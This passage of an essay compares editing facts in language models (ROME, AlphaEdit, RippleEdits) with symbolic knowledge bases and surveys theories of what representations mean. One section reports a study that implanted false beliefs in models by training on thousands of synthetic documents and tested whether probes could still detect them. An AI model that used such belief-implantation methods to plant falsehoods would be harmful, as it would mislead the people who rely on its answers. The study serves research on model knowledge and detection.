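| Facts that should stay the same | The tower is made of iron | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

Models did much better with another name for the subject, such as "La Tour Eiffel", scoring at least 86.8% in every setting. A sixth test covered relations that allow several answers, such as siblings, and checked whether adding one answer left the others unchanged.

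The low scores in the last row are the most surprising, because the model had answered these questions correctly before the edit and the edit should not have changed its answers. CounterFact missed this kind of damage because its neighbouring prompts were about other subjects. The subject's name triggers ROME's update, so the update is most likely to disturb other facts about that subject.

A knowledge base that lacks the rule for Italy would return nothing, and one with an outdated entry would return France. Edited models often fail differently. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers from each of three models after ROME edits. Depending on the model, 20.5% to 27% were the old answer, 31% to 45% avoided answering with text such as "unknown", and 34.5% to 42% were unrelated text or a different wrong object.

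On questions that tested a relation's own rules, GPT-J scored 53.8% after ROME edits to randomly chosen facts but only 5.5% after edits to facts about popular subjects. Popular subjects like the Eiffel Tower probably have more connected facts to update.

The models could draw many of these consequences when the new fact was in the prompt. Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and began the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. This scored more than 10 percentage points higher than ROME on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, and 29 points higher on the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA. Much of the failure therefore comes from how the edit puts the fact into the weights, not from an inability to reason with such facts.

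Later editing methods have improved some of these scores. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for 100 edits to popular subjects with AlphaEdit, a newer method that tries to avoid disturbing existing knowledge. The edited model kept 59.7% of the subject's unrelated facts but scored only 21.0% on applying the relation's rules. It answered none of the questions that referred to the subject through another fact, such as "the tower named after Gustave Eiffel". *SUIT*'s own method also scored zero on these questions, but a sample this small may have contained few usable ones. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested another 100 edits and found that ordinary next-token models kept between 41% and 65% of unrelated facts. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that edited models do worse on questions that take more steps.

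### What should follow from moving the tower?

RippleEdits takes its correct answers from rules its designers wrote, but many edits have no single correct set of consequences. Hase and colleagues give the example of an edit that puts the Space Needle in London, with no source, evidence or conversation to show how to interpret it. Similarly, "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" could mean that engineers moved it last year or that it has always stood there. If they moved it, it was still the centrepiece of the 1889 exhibition in Paris, but if it was always in Rome, the history of that exhibition has to change too. The knowledge base avoids this problem only because it draws no conclusions beyond those its rules allow.

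The conclusions a reasoner should draw from a new fact also depend on its other beliefs, which editing tests rarely check. Hase and colleagues doubt that an edit would trigger revision even in a model with coherent beliefs. Models learn to predict text from a fixed collection, which never requires them to replace an old belief and work out what follows. There is no obvious reason why a few more steps of the same training would set off a process the model never learned. Hase and colleagues mention some evidence that models learn more from reliable sources during later training, so the ability to revise beliefs may not be wholly absent.

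To get a clear standard, Hase and colleagues generated an artificial dataset of sentences about people and places from Wikidata. They made some properties depend on others, so that where someone studied affected their probable occupation. They trained an 83-million-parameter transformer on this text and fitted a Bayesian model, which updates probabilities by the rules of probability theory, to the same data. After each edit, the Bayesian model provided the probabilities that the transformer should have had.

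In one case, an edit changed where a woman named Grace Stone Coates had studied. This should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the transformer's answer did not change accordingly. Across all edits that should have changed a dependent fact like this, the transformer got the edited fact right 100% of the time and the dependent fact right only 1% of the time. Facts about other people barely changed.

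A symbolic system with only strict rules wouldn't predict the new occupation either, because studying somewhere makes a career more likely but doesn't guarantee it. A simpler failure in the same experiment is a better comparison. After an edit, the model gave a high probability to the new sentence but not to the same sentence followed by "is true". Its probabilities for negations and for sentences joined by "and" were incoherent even before any edit, so editing didn't cause all of the incoherence. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better.

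### When an edit damages the structure around it

Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues investigated why an edit can damage facts it was not meant to change in *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2025). They arranged 2,048 invented entities in a ring, with relations such as "two places clockwise" and "one place anticlockwise". They arranged the same entities in two more rings, each in a different random order, and trained a two-layer transformer on paths through all three.

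Before editing, this small model drew consequences well. For some pairs of opposite relations, the training data stated one direction only as part of a longer chain, but the model still answered questions about that direction correctly 94% to 99% of the time. On new combinations of two relations, it scored between 79% and 94%. Its internal vectors for the entities also formed a ring. This is close to having a rule, since the model could work out facts it hadn't seen from a general pattern.

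The researchers then used ROME to give an entity a false neighbour. They measured how far the new neighbour lay from the true one along the ring, and how much accuracy fell on a different ring that the edit was supposed to protect:

| Distance between the true and false neighbour | Change in accuracy on the protected ring, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 place | −1.9 |
| 2 places | −66.7 |
| 3 places | −75.5 |
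| 4 places | −75.4 |

Correcting a fact that the model had learned wrongly also reduced accuracy, by about 22 points. To see what had happened inside, Nishi and colleagues compared the distances between the entities' vectors before and after each edit:

$$R=\frac{\lVert D_{\text{after}}-D_{\text{before}}\rVert}{\lVert D_{\text{before}}\rVert}$$

Each $D$ is a table of the distances between every pair of entities, and the bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. $R$ is zero if the edit changes none of the distances. $R$ averaged 1.8 for false neighbours one place away and about 28 for those four places away. For the corrective edits, the loss of accuracy closely tracked $R$. Nishi and colleagues call the distortion "representation shattering" and think it probably causes the loss of accuracy, but they don't claim to have proved this.

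Adding a false line to a knowledge base doesn't change the other lines. In the transformer, the facts in all three rings depend on the same weights and vectors. This shared structure let the model infer new facts, but it also means that changing one fact can ruin thousands of others.

The effect is probably smaller in large models, since a single ROME edit to GPT-2 XL left most neighbouring facts in CounterFact unchanged. But Nishi and colleagues saw the same pattern in the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, whose vectors for the months form a ring. They made 36 edits to the order of the months, such as making August come eight months after January. The further they moved the answers, the more the ring deformed and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test. Preliminary tests on countries and their cities, which form a tree, gave similar results.

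### Training on thousands of documents

A person told only that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome would have little to reason from. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested a richer way of implanting a false claim. They wrote a description of a world in which the claim was true, had a language model produce 40,000 varied documents set in that world, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on these mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. They compared the result with AlphaEdit, which makes brief edits of the Eiffel Tower kind, and with a prompt that argued for the claim.

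One of their 24 claims was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test generality, they asked the models to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakeries, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The models trained on documents and the prompted models usually gave answers that fit the false temperature, but the models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not.

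The second test measured robustness. Slocum and colleagues told each model that it had learned something false and should answer from first principles, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim, while those trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes generated counterarguments. Longer reasoning made little difference. The reasoning of one trained model, Qwen3-32B, included the common advice of 350°F, but its final answer was still 450°F.

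For the third test, they trained probes to separate true from false statements using the model's internal activations. Standard probes classified most of the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false. A stricter probe, also trained on examples of implanted claims, could still pick out most of them, but it failed on the most plausible ones, such as invented recent events. Even when such a probe succeeds, it may be detecting a quirk of the synthetic documents rather than a sign that the model treats the claim as false.

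Training on documents therefore produced something much more like an ordinary stored fact than weight editing did. But this doesn't show that the model inferred all the consequences. The descriptions that the documents were based on included supporting evidence and likely implications, so the training text may have stated many of them. An operator could get the same effect in a knowledge base that has no rule for deriving the country from the city, by entering both in(Eiffel-Tower, Rome) and in(Eiffel-Tower, Italy). Changes in answers to more distantly related questions are better evidence of inference. For example, a model trained to accept a false law of gravity also changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The comparison also put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because it had to take in these long descriptions as a series of single-sentence changes.

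The model learned implausible claims less thoroughly than plausible ones. After training on documents stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law, it used that law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome contradicts much ordinary knowledge, so it would probably be harder to teach. The knowledge base can also give conflicting answers to different queries, but it stores a new entry however implausible the entry is.

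### Two steps in one pass

Edited models may fail because editing damages them, so it also matters whether unedited models can combine stored facts. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The answer, Yoko Ono, depends on two facts linked by John Lennon, whom the prompt never mentions. They removed prompts that a model could answer by a shortcut, for instance because it already said "Yoko Ono" when asked for the spouse of "Imagine".

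To look for the missing link, they copied the vector at "Imagine" into another prompt that made the model describe whatever the vector represented. When models had answered the original prompt correctly, they produced the linking entity, such as John Lennon, in 46% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. The link usually appeared in early layers. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, it first appeared at about layer 8 on average, while the final answer first appeared at the end of the prompt, at about layer 17. One would expect this order if the model used the first fact to find the second.

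*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar path in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated internal features for Texas and then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, it answered "Sacramento", so the middle step affected the answer. They found that the model also used a more direct route from Dallas to Austin at the same time.

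Biran and colleagues also examined cases in which a model gave both facts correctly when asked about each separately but failed to combine them. The linking entity was often still represented, which suggested that it had appeared too late for the remaining layers to retrieve the second fact. They tested this by copying a vector from a later layer into an earlier one, so that the layers in between could process it again. In up to 66% of the failures, at least one choice of layers produced the correct answer. This figure is a best case, because trying many combinations of layers made a success more likely.

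A symbolic program can use in(Rome, Italy) at any step of a derivation. In these transformers, a fact seems to be usable only in certain layers, so a model can store it and still be unable to use it at the layer where an inference requires it. This may also help explain why edits do badly on questions such as where the tower named after Gustave Eiffel is. ROME changes one layer's response to the name "Eiffel Tower". If the model identifies the tower in the question only in a later layer, the edit is unlikely to affect the answer.

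Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that language models can fail at even one simple operation on a stored fact. They trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then on questions about half of those people, and tested the models on the other half. A model that could give everyone's birth month perfectly still couldn't learn from 25,000 examples to answer whether the month was an even number without first writing the month. It could answer when it wrote the month first. Models asked to compare two people by an attribute with 100 ranked values did barely better than chance after 2.5 million examples.

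Large models, at least, could do the arithmetic. GPT-4 could tell whether the sum of two small numbers in the prompt was even without writing the sum down, but it made mistakes on similar questions about facts it had memorised, such as whether someone was born in an even year. GPT-4 and Llama 3 still made such errors in May 2024. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that language models can't efficiently manipulate stored knowledge. They treat the failure to find a person by their attributes, which is due to the reversal curse, as part of the same problem. This conclusion seems too strong as a general statement, since the models that Biran and colleagues studied sometimes combined two stored facts in one pass. The late retrieval that Biran and colleagues found may also explain some of these failures, because if the birth month only emerges near the top of the network, few layers remain to classify it.

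### Writing the steps down

When a model writes out its reasoning, each word it produces becomes part of its input. A model that has written "The tower is in Rome" processes "Rome" again from the first layer, so it can use any layer to retrieve the fact that Rome is in Italy. The text holds the intermediate result, much as a symbolic program's working memory does. A correct answer reached this way shows that the model can retrieve each fact and combine them once they are written out, but not that it can combine the facts in its weights directly. A correct answer from a single pass is stronger evidence of that, because the model has to use the internal result of one retrieval as the starting point for the next.

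Written reasoning also helps with questions that need only one fact. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni et al., 2026) sampled up to 100 answers per question from two Gemini 2.5 models and Qwen3-32B, with and without reasoning, and checked whether any were correct. Reasoning raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer for every model, nearly doubling it in some cases, and it produced correct answers that the models almost never gave directly. Questions that needed several steps did not benefit more than simple ones, so the gain seems to come mainly from better recall and not from breaking a question into parts.

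Some of the gain didn't depend on what the model wrote. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one set of questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%, because the extra text gave it more computation before it answered. So a model's written steps don't always show how it reached its conclusion.

The content of the reasoning also helped. The model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered directly, but the right one after listing the kings in order. Giving it only the related facts from its reasoning, with statements of the answer removed, recovered most of the benefit. A symbolic program doesn't need such help, because a query that matches a stored line will find it regardless of what the program has just retrieved.

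Calderon and colleagues provide some evidence that reasoning helps models recall stored facts rather than make good guesses. In models trained to reason, thinking before answering recovered only 5% to 15% of the facts that a model hadn't encoded, a much smaller share than it recovered of the encoded ones. It also helped more with rare facts than with popular ones. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gains were 20.1 and 11.3 percentage points, respectively.

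False facts in a model's reasoning can lead it to a wrong answer. On a set of simple questions about well-defined facts, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly 71.1% of the time when all the facts in its reasoning were true, and 32.2% when at least one was false. Harder questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but Gekhman and colleagues still found a gap, though a smaller one, when they compared different attempts at the same question. A false fact in the model's reasoning only makes a wrong answer more likely, unlike in a symbolic program, which reaches the same false conclusion every time it relies on that fact.

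## When do two representations have the same meaning?

Anyone who reads English can tell what in(Eiffel-Tower, Rome) is about, but the program that stores it processes the names as arbitrary symbols. So we have to explain the triple's meaning before we can ask whether a state of the language model has the same meaning.

### What the English words hide

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) warned AI researchers against "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer hopes a piece of code does. Calling a program's main loop UNDERSTAND doesn't show that it understands anything. McDermott advised calling it something like G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still found the claim that it understands convincing.

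To an English reader, the word "in" suggests that the tower is a physical object and can't be in two cities at once, but the small knowledge base contains no such rule. Similarly, a researcher who labels a direction in a language model's activations "located in" is stating a hypothesis about it, and the label isn't evidence for that hypothesis.

Without the English names, the knowledge base is a set of patterns such as p(a, b). Logicians have a standard account of what such patterns mean, which goes back to Alfred Tarski. In this account, an interpretation assigns an object to each name and a set of ordered pairs of objects to each relation like p. The sentence p(a, b) is true under an interpretation if the pair of objects assigned to a and b belongs to the set assigned to p. Logicians call an interpretation a model of the stored sentences if it makes them all true. The account is called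 model theory after this sense of "model", which is unrelated to language models.

In *A critique of pure reason*, McDermott (1987) recalls how Patrick Hayes brought this account into AI. In 1978, Hayes proposed an all-out effort to write down common-sense knowledge in first-order logic. He suggested that Tarski's semantics would let researchers study how to represent knowledge without tying themselves to particular programs.

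But the account leaves a gap, which two sentences are enough to show. Suppose a knowledge base contains only p(a, b) and p(c, d). Here are two interpretations:

| Symbol | One interpretation | Another interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| p | is located in | is less than |
| a | the Eiffel Tower | 7 |
| b | Paris | 8 |
| c | the Colosseum | 3 |
| d | Rome | 4 |

Both sentences are true under both interpretations. The tower is in Paris and the Colosseum is in Rome, and 7 is less than 8 and 3 is less than 4. Adding the rule about places inside other places doesn't rule out the numerical interpretation, because "less than" obeys it too. If x is less than y and y is less than z, then x is less than z.

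Another line might exclude these particular numbers, but some interpretation in numbers will always remain. For example, the Colosseum is not in Paris, so an operator could add that p(c, b) is false, which doesn't fit the current numbers because 3 is less than 8. But we can assign a different number to every tower, city and country, and let p hold between two numbers exactly when the place assigned the first is located in the place assigned the second. Every sentence that was true of the places is then true of the numbers, however many lines the knowledge base has.

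Model theory explains what makes a sentence true under an interpretation and which sentences follow from others, but not why one interpretation is the right one. For the triple in(Eiffel-Tower, Rome), the obvious explanation is that the people who wrote it meant the tower and the city. That explanation doesn't apply to a language model's weights, because nobody wrote them with such meanings in mind.

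### Newell's knowledge level

In *The Knowledge Level* (a 1980 address, also published as an article in 1982), Newell holds that a data structure represents something because the procedures that process it, taken together, transform it in ways that fit that interpretation. In the small knowledge base, this doesn't rule out interpreting the symbols as numbers, since matching and chaining fit that interpretation just as well. A travel program that uses the triples to sell train tickets would rule it out, because the program uses the symbol that could otherwise mean 8 to send customers to Paris.

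Newell also separated knowledge from the structures that hold it. Computer scientists already described machines at several levels, including circuits, logic and programs. Each level has its own components and laws, so a programmer can write software without knowing how the circuits work. Newell proposed another level directly above programs, where a system has only knowledge and goals. The one law at this level is that the system does whatever its knowledge indicates will achieve its goals. Murdock (1997), in a summary of Newell's article, describes this as separating the content of information from its form and the means of accessing it.

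Suppose one travel program stores in(Eiffel-Tower, Paris), and another stores the tower's coordinates and an outline of each city. They have no symbol in common, but if a visitor wants to see the tower, both will book a train to Paris. At the knowledge level, both have the same knowledge of where the tower is.

This description leaves out how hard the knowledge is to access, which can matter a great deal. Newell discusses a puzzle in which someone removes two opposite corners from a chequered board and tries to cover the rest with dominoes, each of which covers two squares. A program that represents the task as all the possible ways of laying dominoes seems to face a hopeless search. One that represents it as the number of black and white squares can show at once that the task is impossible. Each domino covers one square of each colour, but opposite corners have the same colour, so removing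 them leaves 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other.

Language models also depart furthest from Newell's picture in how they access knowledge. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother but, when given her name, could not name her son. An agent that knew how the two are related and wanted to answer correctly would answer both questions. Newell's law fits a knowledge base with a good query program, but not a system that can use a piece of knowledge in only one direction. Describing a system at the knowledge level also presupposes that its knowledge is about something, so it can't explain what makes that knowledge about the Eiffel Tower.

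### Carrying the same information

Philosophers have tried to explain what gives a representation its content without assuming a reader who already understands the symbols. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) surveys the leading theories and argues that language models meet a main condition of each. This argument is about activations, not stored weights. It also doesn't establish that a model's states match particular triples, because a model could represent the world in some way without any of its states having the same content as a particular triple.

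Informational theories start from the sense in which smoke carries information about fire. In Fred Dretske's version from 1981, a state $S$ carries the information that $p$ if, given $S$ and certain background conditions, $p$ is certain:

$$P(p\mid S)=1$$

Other philosophers require only that $S$ make $p$ more probable. On both views, two states have the same content if they carry the same information, whatever their physical form.

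The definition works better if its probabilities cover different ways that things could have gone. Otherwise, a fact that never changes has a probability of 1 whatever state a system is in. The Eiffel Tower has always been in Paris, so even a model's vector for "frog" would carry the information that it is there. But if Eiffel had built his tower in Lyon, a typist would have entered in(Eiffel-Tower, Lyon), and the training text would have put it in Lyon too. In this sense, the triple and the model's state both depend on where the tower is, so they could carry the same information.

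Probes can test whether a vector carries information about the city, because a probe can recover the city only if it does. But the model may never use what the probe recovers. Millière and Buckner therefore describe a second condition, included in most naturalistic theories, that the information must also guide what the system does.

Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate the difference with Othello-GPT, a transformer that researchers trained on lists of moves from the game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Probes could predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. In principle, the activations might have recorded only the moves, and the probe might have learned the rules during its own training and used them to work out the board. So the researchers edited the activations to match a board with one piece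 changed. The model's predicted moves changed to suit the new position, which is good evidence that the model was using the information about the board.

The claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome is a harder case because it is false, so no state of any system carries the information that the tower is there. The edited weights of GPT-J carry information about Meng and colleagues, who edited them, and a false line in a knowledge base carries information about what somebody typed. If content were only information, neither system could represent the tower as being in Rome.

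Philosophers call this the problem of misrepresentation. In the usual example, flies trigger a certain state in a frog's brain, but occasionally a bee does too. If the state means whatever triggers it, then it means "fly or bee", and a frog that snaps at a bee has made no mistake. Jerry Fodor proposed a solution, which Goldstein and Levinstein explain with zebras. A mule with painted stripes can make someone think of a zebra, but only because zebras trigger that thought. Zebras would still trigger it if painted mules didn't, so the thought is about zebras and is wrong about the mule.

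### What a state is for

Teleosemantic theories solve the problem by appealing to function. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, because pumping blood kept past hearts in existence. Similarly, a state can have the function of indicating something even when it fails to. Toads have a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects, and natural selection favoured toads that had it because it helped them catch flies. On one such theory, the state represents small, dark, moving objects because it has the function of responding to them. On this view, two states have the same content if they have the function of indicating the same thing.

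Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, applies Dretske's later account, from 1988, to neural networks. It takes three steps:

1. An internal state reliably indicates some feature of the surroundings, such as ripe fruit overhead.
2. The system comes to use that state as a switch for an action, such as reaching up, because the state indicates the fruit.
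3. The state now represents the fruit, and it can occur by mistake when there is none.

The second step concerns why the state came to control the action. There are two ways to explain why a boiler has just come on. One is that the cold bent a metal strip in the thermostat, which closed a circuit. The other is that an engineer connected the strip to the boiler because the strip's shape indicates the temperature. Dretske calls the bending a triggering cause and the engineer's reason a structuring cause. The state's meaning is part of the second explanation.

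An engineer supplies that reason in a thermostat, and Grzankowski thinks the same is true of an ordinary computer. Suppose a computer holds eight bits, four that specify an operation and four that specify a memory location. The bits mean "load address 3 into register 6" only because of how someone designed the machine, and they could just as well have meant something else. He concludes that their meaning comes entirely from outside the machine. The same is true of the triple in a GOFAI program.

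Training can make a network use a state because of what it indicates, without an engineer choosing that state. Grzankowski thinks this could give the network's states a meaning of their own, which philosophers call original intentionality. He regards Othello-GPT as a promising case if its researchers have interpreted it correctly. If he is right, a model's state and a triple could have the same content but get it from different sources, much as a road sign and a commuter's memory can both be about the way to the station.

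Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training counts as selection because it keeps weights that reduce prediction errors, much as natural selection keeps traits that help animals survive. They see no reason why it should matter for function that mutations are random whereas training moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error. A harder problem is whether training selects states for tracking the Eiffel Tower or only for predicting words, which is part of the grounding problem that Mollo and Millière raise.

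### An edit that training never selected

The Rome edit is difficult for Dretske's account because the second step requires that the state once indicated what it now represents, and no state ever indicated that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome. Training selected the weights that lead to "Paris", and Meng and colleagues then used a formula to change one matrix. Part of the ROME method searches for the best new vector, which is a kind of selection, but it favours vectors that make the model output "Rome" rather than vectors that indicate where the tower is.

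A child whose brother tells her that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome plainly has a false belief about the tower, even though she has never had a state that indicated this. Her case counts against one response to the edited weights in GPT-J, which is to accept that they represent nothing because they never indicated that the tower is in Rome. On this view, the model now outputs "Rome" in the way a bent thermostat switches on the boiler in summer, but the same reasoning would imply that the child has no belief about where the tower is.

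Another possible answer is that a state means what its designers intended. Millière and Buckner note that such intentions might give some artificial systems their functions. The edited weights would then mean that the tower is in Rome because the researchers intended them to, just as a line in a knowledge base means what its author intended. Oddly, editing would then make a neural network more like a symbolic program than training does. Intentions also don't guarantee that a state works as intended. The edit that moved the Louvre to Rome also affected an answer about Barack Obama, which nobody intended.

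A better answer is that the false line in(Eiffel-Tower, Rome) gets its content from its parts, as a false sentence gets its meaning from ordinary words. The line is new to the knowledge base, but Eiffel-Tower already appears in a true line about the tower and Rome in a true line about Italy. The order of the names shows which is located in which. Fodor's idea about zebras also fits here, since a symbol for Rome can appear in a false line only because it is already connected to Rome.

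The same answer applies to a language model if its false state also has parts with established functions. The edited matrix is new, but training selected the later layers that turn its output into the model's response. If the edit adds a vector of the kind those layers normally use for a city, the vector could represent Rome even though nothing selected it for this fact. Something like this happened when Ravfogel and colleagues gave a frozen network new vectors in a format it had already learned to process.

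ROME edits fit this answer less well, because Benz and colleagues traced an inserted birthplace and found that it emerged in much earlier layers than the original one. The false claims that Slocum and colleagues taught with thousands of documents are better candidates, because they entered the weights through ordinary training. So whether the model's state for a false fact means the same as the triple depends partly on whether the two have similar parts.

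A model can give a false answer even when its internal representation is correct. Millière and Buckner describe a way to test whether the representation caused the error, using grammar as an example. Suppose a model gives a singular subject a plural verb. If a probe shows that the model's internal state encodes "plural", and changing the state to "singular" corrects the verb, then the state probably misrepresented the subject's number and caused the error. When GPT-J repeated false claims from its prompt, however, Hernandez and colleagues could often still decode the true answer from the subject's vector, so in those cases the error probably arose elsewhere.

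This check assumes a theory of what the state should represent. A ROME edit passes it trivially, because undoing the edit brings back "Paris". Passing therefore doesn't show whether the edited state represents Rome or merely causes the model to output the word "Rome".

### Playing the same role

On a conceptual-role theory, a representation gets its meaning from the inferences that lead to it and the inferences that follow from it. Two representations have the same meaning if they play the same role in inference. Millière and Buckner report that Piantadosi and Hill used this theory in 2022 to argue that language models grasp meanings. People understand "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" without being able to point to an example of either. If such concepts get their meaning from their connections to other concepts, a model could learn their meanings from text, which is full of evidence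 about those connections.

If this theory is right, answering the question about use leaves almost no separate question about meaning, and experiments on what models infer are also experiments on what their states mean. The RippleEdits results, for example, would show a difference in meaning as well as a failure to draw a consequence. If an edited model places the tower in Rome but not in Italy, "in Rome" would mean something different in that model than in a knowledge base that has the rule about places.

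The same reasoning applies within symbolic AI. If the rule is removed, the line in(Eiffel-Tower, Rome) no longer leads to in(Eiffel-Tower, Italy), so the line's meaning changes though its text stays the same. Even adding an unrelated fact, such as in(Louvre, Paris), gives the symbol Paris a new role. If every inference contributes to meaning, no two systems with different beliefs mean the same thing, a consequence philosophers call meaning holism.

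Holism makes it hard to say that GPT-J represented the Eiffel Tower as being in Paris before the edit and the same tower as being in Rome after it. If the edit changed the role of "Eiffel Tower", it also changed what the name means, so the representations before and after the edit are about different things. To avoid this conclusion, a theorist has to separate the inferences that define a concept from those that merely express beliefs about it, and philosophers have not agreed on how to do this.

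The triple also has a simpler role than the language model's representation. In the small knowledge base, "in" obeys only one rule, which "less than" also obeys, so its role isn't specific to location. The language model connects the tower with iron, France, tourists and much else, but it applies these connections unevenly, while the knowledge base applies its rule exactly. The two representations are therefore unlikely to have the same role, even before either is edited.

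Ned Block, who developed this theory in the 1980s, included the links between thoughts, perception and action in a concept's role. Millière and Buckner point out that language models have neither sensory inputs nor behaviour in any straightforward sense. The small knowledge base has neither. Because of these links to the world, two representations can have the same function within their systems but different meanings. The cards in Paris and in Paris, Texas, could have the same words and play the same role in their offices' paperwork, and still be about different towers. A theory that counted only the inferences inside each office would give them the same meaning.

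### Sharing a structure

A map represents a region because the distances between its marks mirror the distances between places. Structural theories extend this idea to states of a mind or a network. According to these theories, two systems of representation share content if their internal relations mirror the same relations in the world.

Language models have some structure of this kind. Goldstein and Levinstein describe work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that simple linear probes could recover the locations of places from the activations of Llama-2 models. The models encoded the locations of cities and landmarks in the same way, even when the prompts changed. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few examples of how words such as "left" and "right" apply to a grid of numbers. GPT-3 could work out directions that the examples left out. It could still do so when the researchers rotated the grids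 so that the words no longer had their usual directions, which makes it less likely that the model was repeating memorised descriptions.

The content of a map-like state would only partly overlap with that of in(Eiffel-Tower, Paris). The map gives the tower's distance from the Louvre, which the triple omits, and the triple places the tower inside a city, which a map shows only if it includes the city's boundary. A single triple also has very little structure to compare, just two names in a certain order. It makes more sense to compare a whole knowledge base, in which landmarks belong to cities and cities to countries, with a whole region of a model's activation space.

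Different parts of the world can have the same structure, so the numbers 7, 8, 3 and 4 are a problem here too. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure alone may not settle what a representation is about. Millière and Buckner describe a common further requirement, that the system's success must depend on the match. Othello-GPT seems to meet this requirement, since its predictions depend on its internal representation of the board. Philosophers still dispute whether ordinary language models use their maps of the real world in the same way.

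On this theory, a false fact is a distortion in the map, like the bent ring of months that Nishi and colleagues found after their edits to Llama 3. Editing the Eiffel Tower's location might not distort the map. Suppose the model answers "Rome" after the edit, but a probe still maps the tower's vector to the coordinates of Paris. A structural theorist would then have good reason to conclude that the model still represents the tower as being in Paris.

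### How finely does meaning divide?

These theories differ over what gives a state its content, but another question is when two representations have the same content. Philosophers often treat the content of a statement as the set of possible worlds in which it is true, where a possible world is a complete way things could have been. On this view, in(Eiffel-Tower, Paris) and contains(Paris, Eiffel-Tower) have the same content, since neither could be true without the other.

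Sets of possible worlds are too coarse to separate some statements that differ in meaning. "7 is less than 8" and "3 is less than 4" are both true in every possible world, so they would have the same content. So would every other truth of arithmetic, including those nobody has discovered. Gottlob Frege divided content more finely by including the way a statement presents its subject, or its mode of presentation. For example, the French also call the Eiffel Tower *la dame de fer*, the iron lady, and a visitor may know that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris without knowing that *la dame de fer* is.

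The choice between these views affects how to describe the reversal curse. If content is a set of worlds, "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother" and "Tom Cruise is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son" express the same content, which GPT-4 has but can retrieve only when asked about Cruise. If contents are finer-grained, the two sentences may express different contents, and GPT-4 may have one and lack the other. Part of the disagreement about whether models have stored the reverse fact is therefore about how to count contents, and further experiments would not settle that part. Coda-Forno and colleagues found signs of two separate entries in models that could answer questions in both directions. This finding holds on either view because it concerns the number of stored entries, not the number of contents.

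Symbols in a knowledge base distinguish content very finely, since two names for the tower are unrelated until an entry links them. The edited models in RippleEdits usually handled another name for the subject correctly, but not a description that relied on another fact. Their content is therefore less fine-grained than the triple's with respect to names, but still more fine-grained than a set of possible worlds.

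Even if we settle how finely content divides, it can be hard to tell which content a state has. Grzankowski points to progress on this with Othello-GPT. Researchers first looked for an encoding of black, white and empty squares, and needed fairly complex probes to read it. Others then found that much simpler probes worked if they looked for "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead. When black is to move, "black" and "mine" pick out the same squares, but when the turn passes to white, "mine" picks out the white squares. The simpler encoding suggests that the model represents whose piece is on a square rather than the piece's colour.

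A similar doubt applies to the vector at "Tower", which might represent the tower as being in Paris or only as having something to do with Paris. The subject heads that Chughtai and colleagues found fit the second reading, because they promote words associated with the subject regardless of the question. Subjects strongly associated with one city but located in another, such as the Paris Las Vegas hotel, could help distinguish the two. If the part of the model's state that supplies a location gave Las Vegas for the hotel and Paris for the tower, it would be responding to more than association.

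### Is similar meaning enough?

Two people who disagree about many things can still mean nearly the same thing by "Paris", so requiring identical meanings may be too strict. The philosopher Paul Churchland developed this idea for neural networks. He identified the content of a network's state with its position in the space of possible activations, and held that nearby states have similar contents. On his view, changing one belief would shift a concept's meaning slightly instead of replacing it.

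Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in the 1990s that distance makes sense only within a single space. To say that a state of one network is close to a state of another, we first have to know that the axes of both networks stand for the same features. That is already a claim about sameness of meaning, which similarity was supposed to replace. The same difficulty arises for people. If two people have similar concepts of Paris because they share most of their beliefs about it, then some of their beliefs must be exactly the same.

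Churchland replied in 1998, drawing on work by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, that one can compare the distances inside one network with the distances inside the other. Suppose two small networks have these vectors:

| Landmark | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Louvre | (3, 0) | (1, 4) |
| Colosseum | (3, 4) | (5, 4) |

No landmark has the same coordinates in both networks, but the distances between landmarks are the same: 3 from the Eiffel Tower to the Louvre, 4 from the Louvre to the Colosseum and 5 from the Eiffel Tower to the Colosseum. We can therefore tell that the landmarks are arranged the same way without matching the networks' axes. Nishi and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to measure how much an edit had distorted a single network.

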